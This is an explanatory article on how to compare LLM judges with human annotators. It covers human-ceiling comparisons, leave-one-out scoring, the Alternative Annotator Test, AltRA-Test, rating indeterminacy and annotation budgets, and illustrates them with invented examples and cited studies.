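After evaluators remove mistakes, some judgements still differ for good reasons, and how evaluators turn these into a score can determine which model scores higher. In the invented three-word example, one annotator highlighted words 1 and 2, another highlighted words 2 and 3, and the third highlighted words 1 and 3. Suppose model X highlights all three words and model Y highlights words 1 and 2.

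| Overlap with | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| The majority highlight (all three words) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Each annotator, averaged | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| The closest annotator | 0.67 | 1.00 |

X scores higher than Y when the standard is the majority or the average person, but lower when a model only has to match one person's reasons. The last method is very lenient here because the annotators between them chose all three possible pairs of words, so a model that marked any two words at random would also score 1.00.

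X has an overlap of 0.67 with each annotator, but the annotators have only 0.33 with each other. Its developer could truthfully report that X agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other, even though none of them gave the same highlight as X.

### What "human-level agreement" means

Evaluators often compare a model's score with a human ceiling, the score that a person would get in the model's place. In the three-word example, a person scores 0.33 against the other annotators individually and 0.67 against a majority that includes their own vote. If the reference is the words that both other annotators marked, a person scores 0. A paper could report any of these three scores as human-level agreement.

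The same problem arises with ordinary labels. Suppose three people and a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model is exactly as good as the people, but the comparison can make it look better or worse:

- Two people agree with each other on 68% of the questions.
- The model agrees with the majority of the three people on 74%.
- A person agrees with the majority, including their own vote, on 84%.

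The model beats people if the evaluator compares the first two figures but loses if the evaluator compares the last two. The majority is a better target than one person because it cancels out some individual mistakes. A person whose own vote counts toward the majority has a further advantage.

For a fair comparison, evaluators score the model and the person against the same kind of reference. They can compare the model with each individual and the individuals with each other. They can also leave out one person at a time and score both that person and the model against the others. In the invented example, the model and the people would then get the same score.

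Scoring a model against individual annotators instead of their majority label can change the conclusion. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, had three people decide whether captions matched images, and tested o3, a reasoning model from 2025, as an LLM judge. Its kappa with the majority was 0.65, within the range of 0.64 to 0.68 that the people reached with each other, but its kappa with individual annotators was only 0.57 to 0.61. They conclude that o3 is close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one. The gap between o3's agreement with individuals and the people's agreement with each other is small, and they give no margin of error for it, so it is only modest evidence that o3 was worse than a fourth person would have been.

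Evaluators still make the uneven comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) validates its LLM judges by measuring their kappas against the combined labels of five experts (0.77 to 0.84), then comparing those with the kappas between pairs of experts. Its conclusion that the judges are comparable to people may well be right, but the support for it comes from the judges' kappas with individual experts, which were also high, at 0.66 to 0.88.

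A model can also score above the human ceiling. If the model in the invented example were always right, it would agree with each person 80% of the time, well above the 68% that people reach with each other. A score above the ceiling can mean that the model makes fewer mistakes than people do, or that, like X, it gives an answer that partly matches everyone.

### Judges that seem to beat people on disputed items

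*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of ceiling matters on three software datasets, in which people had rated code summaries, the messages programmers write to explain a change, and the readability of code. For each dataset, the paper used the LLM judge that had done best in the original study.

The judge's apparent lead over people on readability disappeared when both were compared in the same way. The judge had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine people's ratings, while the people had an alpha of 0.23 with each other. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other eight, the human alpha rose to 0.40. People also scored higher when individuals were compared with individuals, with 0.18 against the judge's 0.11. With only 124 pieces of code, neither human lead was statistically significant.

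Leaving one person out doesn't solve every problem, because evaluators sometimes look separately at the items on which people disagreed most. When GPT-4-turbo rated how adequately summaries described code, its alpha with the median was 0.41 to 0.45 on summaries that three people had each rated differently, while the human figure was about 0.

This lead comes at least partly from how the items were chosen. If an evaluator picks items because three people disagreed about them, those three will necessarily have low agreement on them. Anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection is more likely to be near the middle. To show this, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries using only the other two people's disagreement. That person had an apparent lead of 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code. GPT-4-turbo had smaller leads on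 the same summaries, at 0.26 and 0.30.

The same effect makes the judge look worse on items where everyone agreed. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) had alphas between 0.52 and 0.68 on summaries that all three people had rated identically for adequacy. The human alpha was 1.00 only because the researchers had selected summaries with perfect agreement. A fourth person would probably have disagreed with some of those ratings too.

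Across all items, the newer models did not consistently match people's ratings better than the older judges. The comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies chose each one as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models had to use prompts that had suited the older judges. The result still gives evaluators a reason to check a new judge against human ratings instead of assuming that a more capable model will agree better with people.

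He and colleagues also propose a single score for ranking judges, Human-Ceiling Agreement. It compares a judge with individual raters, where 0 means random scoring and 1 means human agreement, and gives more weight to items on which people agree. On one criterion for the programmers' messages, the most disputed half of the items get only 17% of the weight. The score makes sense for checking whether a judge picks up what people agree on, but it would be a poor choice for someone who cares about the disagreements.

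High agreement can also hide a failure to find rare cases. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), LLMs checked sentence pairs from a grammar benchmark, and 5.5% of the pairs needed flagging. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 87% for a single person. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs that needed flagging, while a single person found 47%. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs.

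### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even a fair human ceiling doesn't tell researchers how close to it a judge must come before they can use it instead of a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and the LLM judge labels the same items.
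2. Leave out one person. On each item that person labelled, calculate how well their label matches the remaining people's labels, and do the same for the judge.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, by more than chance would explain, the judge wins against that person.
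5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The judge gets this allowance because it costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a judge can fall further behind people who cost more to hire.

In an invented example with 100 items, the judge and the left-out person tie on 70. The person is closer to the others on 17 and the judge is closer on 13. Counting ties for both, the person's share is 0.87 and the judge's is 0.83, so the judge is behind by 0.04. If the person is an expert, the test has to show that the judge is less than 0.2 behind, and it does so easily (p = 0.002). If the person is a crowd worker, the margin is 0.1, and 100 items aren't enough to show that the judge is within it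 (p = 0.14). The same labels therefore lead to opposite results. The judge can pass despite scoring lower than the person because passing means that a judge is good enough for its price, not that it is better.

The correction in step 5 is necessary because each test can produce a false win. With ten annotators and a 5% risk per test, the chance of at least one false win would be about 40% if the tests were independent. Because each annotator also belongs to the group the others are compared with, the tests are dependent. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for dependence and keeps the expected share of wins that are false to at most 5%.

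They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no examples.

| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Judge sentiment about parts of a restaurant visit | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
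| Give a restaurant review a star rating | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Describe an abstract shape | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Answer questions about how climate articles frame an issue | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
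| Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 cases, and most of the passes came from three fairly simple tasks. On the three tasks with expert annotators, they passed in only 2 of 18 cases despite the larger allowance. Better prompts helped on one of these, the summaries, where two models passed when given four examples. All of these models are now old, so the pass rates are a poor guide to current models.

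The results also differed within the skin lesion dataset, where every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A pass on the whole dataset would therefore not be a good reason to trust a judge's ratings of asymmetry.

### What the test assumes about disagreement

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer for ordinary labels and the average for numerical ratings. The test therefore rewards a judge for finding what annotators have in common, as the single-answer view recommends.

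A judge can win every comparison in this test without ever reproducing the judgement of a consistent minority. In the earlier example, three of ten people always call a kind of post offensive and the other seven never do. A judge that always answers "not offensive" ties with each of the seven. It also beats each of the three dissenters, because it is closer than they are to the remaining nine people, so it wins all ten comparisons. Calderon and colleagues value every annotator's perspective and suggest a modified test that respects minority opinions, but the standard version can't detect this problem.

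It can't separate the two models in the three-word example either. If the score in step 2 is the average overlap with the remaining annotators, each person gets 0.33. Model X gets 0.67 whoever is left out, so it beats all three people. Model Y ties with the person whose highlight it copied and beats the other two. Ties count as successes, so both models succeed against all three people.

A judge is more likely to fail when people disagree a lot without a clear majority, because nobody matches the remaining annotators consistently. Calderon and colleagues think such a failure can be useful, since it may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. But on a truly subjective task, the failure might be due more to the task than to the judge.

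### When different people label different items

The test has to know who gave each label, and each person has to label enough items for a separate comparison. Many projects don't meet these conditions, because crowd workers come and go or because the published data leave out their identities. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, designed a successor for such data. (They describe the earlier test as requiring the same people to label every item. Calderon and colleagues in fact applied it to data with partial overlap, including a dataset where 13 people gave about two labels per item.)

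The new test doesn't use the annotators' identities. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and, for each item, a small panel of human labels, usually three. It then replaces one label in each panel with the LLM judge's label and measures whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the judge passes if the test shows that alpha stays above 0.56.

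Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used the prompt that suited it best. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. In simulations, the new test made more correct decisions than the old one. But every simulated item had one true label that people observed with some noise, so the simulations provide little evidence about tasks where people have different standards.

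Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators may have too little agreement for a judge to preserve. Many rationales would barely qualify, including the LiveNLI highlights, whose average alpha is 0.22. As with the older test, a judge can also pass while disagreeing with a small group of annotators. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group where the labels record group membership.

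### When a person would accept more than one answer

All of these comparisons treat the answer a person gave as the only one they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where one rater considers several answers reasonable, usually because the item lacks context or the instructions are vague. Most tasks still require the rater to choose one.

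Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Twenty think "yes" is the only reasonable answer, 50 think "no" is, and 30 think either would be fine. If those 30 have to choose and split evenly, the result is 35 "yes" and 65 "no". A group in which 35 people accept only "yes" and 65 accept only "no" would produce the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover which answers raters found acceptable from such forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option for those cases.

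This can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. Imagine a set of comments for which people accept both answers but say "no" when they have to choose. Judge A also accepts both, but says "yes" when it has to choose. Judge B accepts only "no". B matches every forced answer and A matches none, even though A accepts the same answers people do. A moderator who wants to hide anything that could reasonably count as toxic would be much better off with A.

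Guerdan and colleagues instead ask people and LLM judges for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. Evaluators then calculate the share of people who included each answer. In the example with 100 people, "yes" gets 50% and "no" gets 80%. These shares aren't a label distribution, because they can add up to more than 100%. The best judge is the one whose shares are closest to people's, usually measured by the average squared difference. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat comments that have two reasonable answers.

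They compared this method with forced choice on 11 rating tasks and eight commercial LLMs. Judges selected by forced choice performed up to 30% worse than those selected by response sets. On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. This is the largest loss they report, so the usual loss is presumably smaller.

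This also matters more when people often find several answers acceptable. It probably mattered little in LiveNLI, where annotators could choose several labels but rarely did. Response sets can still contain mistakes, because a rater who misreads an item may accept a wrong answer along with the right one.

This problem probably affects rationales more than labels, since few people would insist that their highlight is the only good one. In the three-word example, each annotator might accept any two of the words but reject a highlight of the whole text. All three would then accept model Y's highlight and reject model X's, even though X matched the majority highlight perfectly. An evaluator would have to ask the annotators to find this out.

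### How many people and how many items

The different methods need different amounts of shared labelling:

| Method | People | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one person out and compare them with the rest | At least 4 per item | No fixed minimum |
| Select disputed items with one group and score with another | At least 6 per item | No fixed minimum |
| Alternative Annotator Test | At least 3 in total, with known identities | 50 to 100, or up to 150 with a small allowance |
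| AltRA-Test | At least 3 per item, who may differ between items | About 100 |

The first two minimums come from He and colleagues. With only three people, the one left out is compared with just two others, whose combined rating is hardly more stable than one person's. The numbers of items given for the two tests were often enough for a good judge to pass, but a judge only slightly better than the test requires would need more.

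With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between more items and more people per item. If the score is an average of ratings, more items are usually better, because each new item reduces both the noise from raters and the risk of an unrepresentative sample. But more items don't help when too few people judge each one to show how opinion is divided. With only three annotators per item, a model that predicts a 60/40 split perfectly will still appear off by an average of 0.23, even over a million items.

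*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses simulations based on seven real datasets to find out when a measured difference between two models would show up again if someone repeated the experiment. For the same total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than rating more items fewer times each. The usual three to five annotators per item may therefore be far too few for some comparisons.

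The best number of raters per item rises again once researchers account for raters' habits. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so their ratings aren't independent evidence. In simulations from *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for these habits raised the best number from 40 to 100 on the DICES dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Giving separate batches of items to separate groups of raters also increased the total number of ratings needed, because each group had its own habits. Dividing the work this way also makes it hard to tell whether a batch is difficult or its raters are strict.

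Few projects can afford 100 people per item, so some combine a small number of human labels with many from an LLM judge. Researchers use the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and correct its results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, on items chosen at random and not used to tune the judge. It also advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2. At 0.2, combining 50 human labels with unlimited judge labels would estimate an average only about as precisely as 63 human labels alone (50 / 0.8).

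The same guidance recommends mixing human and LLM labels only where people agree substantially, and otherwise labelling everything by hand or with a trusted automatic measure. An LLM judge therefore saves the least work on the tasks where people disagree most.

### Choosing a standard for a purpose

As in the earlier search experiments, rankings of systems can change little even when judges disagree a lot about individual documents. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four experts and three LLMs judged legal documents in Portuguese for 46 searches. The LLMs were too generous, and their kappas with people were only 0.32 to 0.53. Yet their judgements often ranked 15 search systems almost as the experts' combined judgements did, with a tau above 0.90, and sometimes came closer to that ranking than a single expert's did. The LLMs could stand in for people on metrics that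 depend on the order of the results, but were less reliable for precision and recall.

An evaluation report should include a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, whatever the evaluation's purpose. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found in *Reliability without Validity* that LLM judges are commonly validated by the percentage of exact matches, which makes them look better at telling good answers from bad than they are. The table lists suggestions for what else to report for each purpose.

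| Purpose | Human standard | Metric | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers that someone can check | One answer, settled by review | Accuracy, plus precision and recall for rare labels | Who settled disputes and how; how many labels they changed |
| Rank search engines or models | One set of judgements, with a second set as a check | Tau between the two rankings | Tau among the top systems alone; any link between the judge and the systems |
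| Predict how a population will answer | The label distribution | Total variation distance or Jensen-Shannon divergence | Who answered and what they were asked; people per item; the distance between two human samples |
| Serve people or groups with different standards | Each person's own judgements | Average score for each group, and the lowest | People per group; agreement within each group |
| Compare a model's highlights with people's | Each annotator's highlight, kept whole | Average overlap, with overlap with the closest annotator as a second figure | Overlap between people; length of the highlights |
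| Replace annotators with an LLM judge | The remaining annotators, or a panel with one label replaced | Alternative Annotator Test or AltRA-Test | The allowance; number of items; human agreement; separate results for each kind of question |
| Choose a judge where several answers are reasonable | Every answer that people accept | Average squared difference for each answer | The instructions for unclear cases; how the user will treat them |
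| Decide whether a model's reasoning is sound | Any reasoning that competent people accept | Share of rationales accepted, or a rubric score | Who judged; whether they answered before reading; how often they accepted human rationales |
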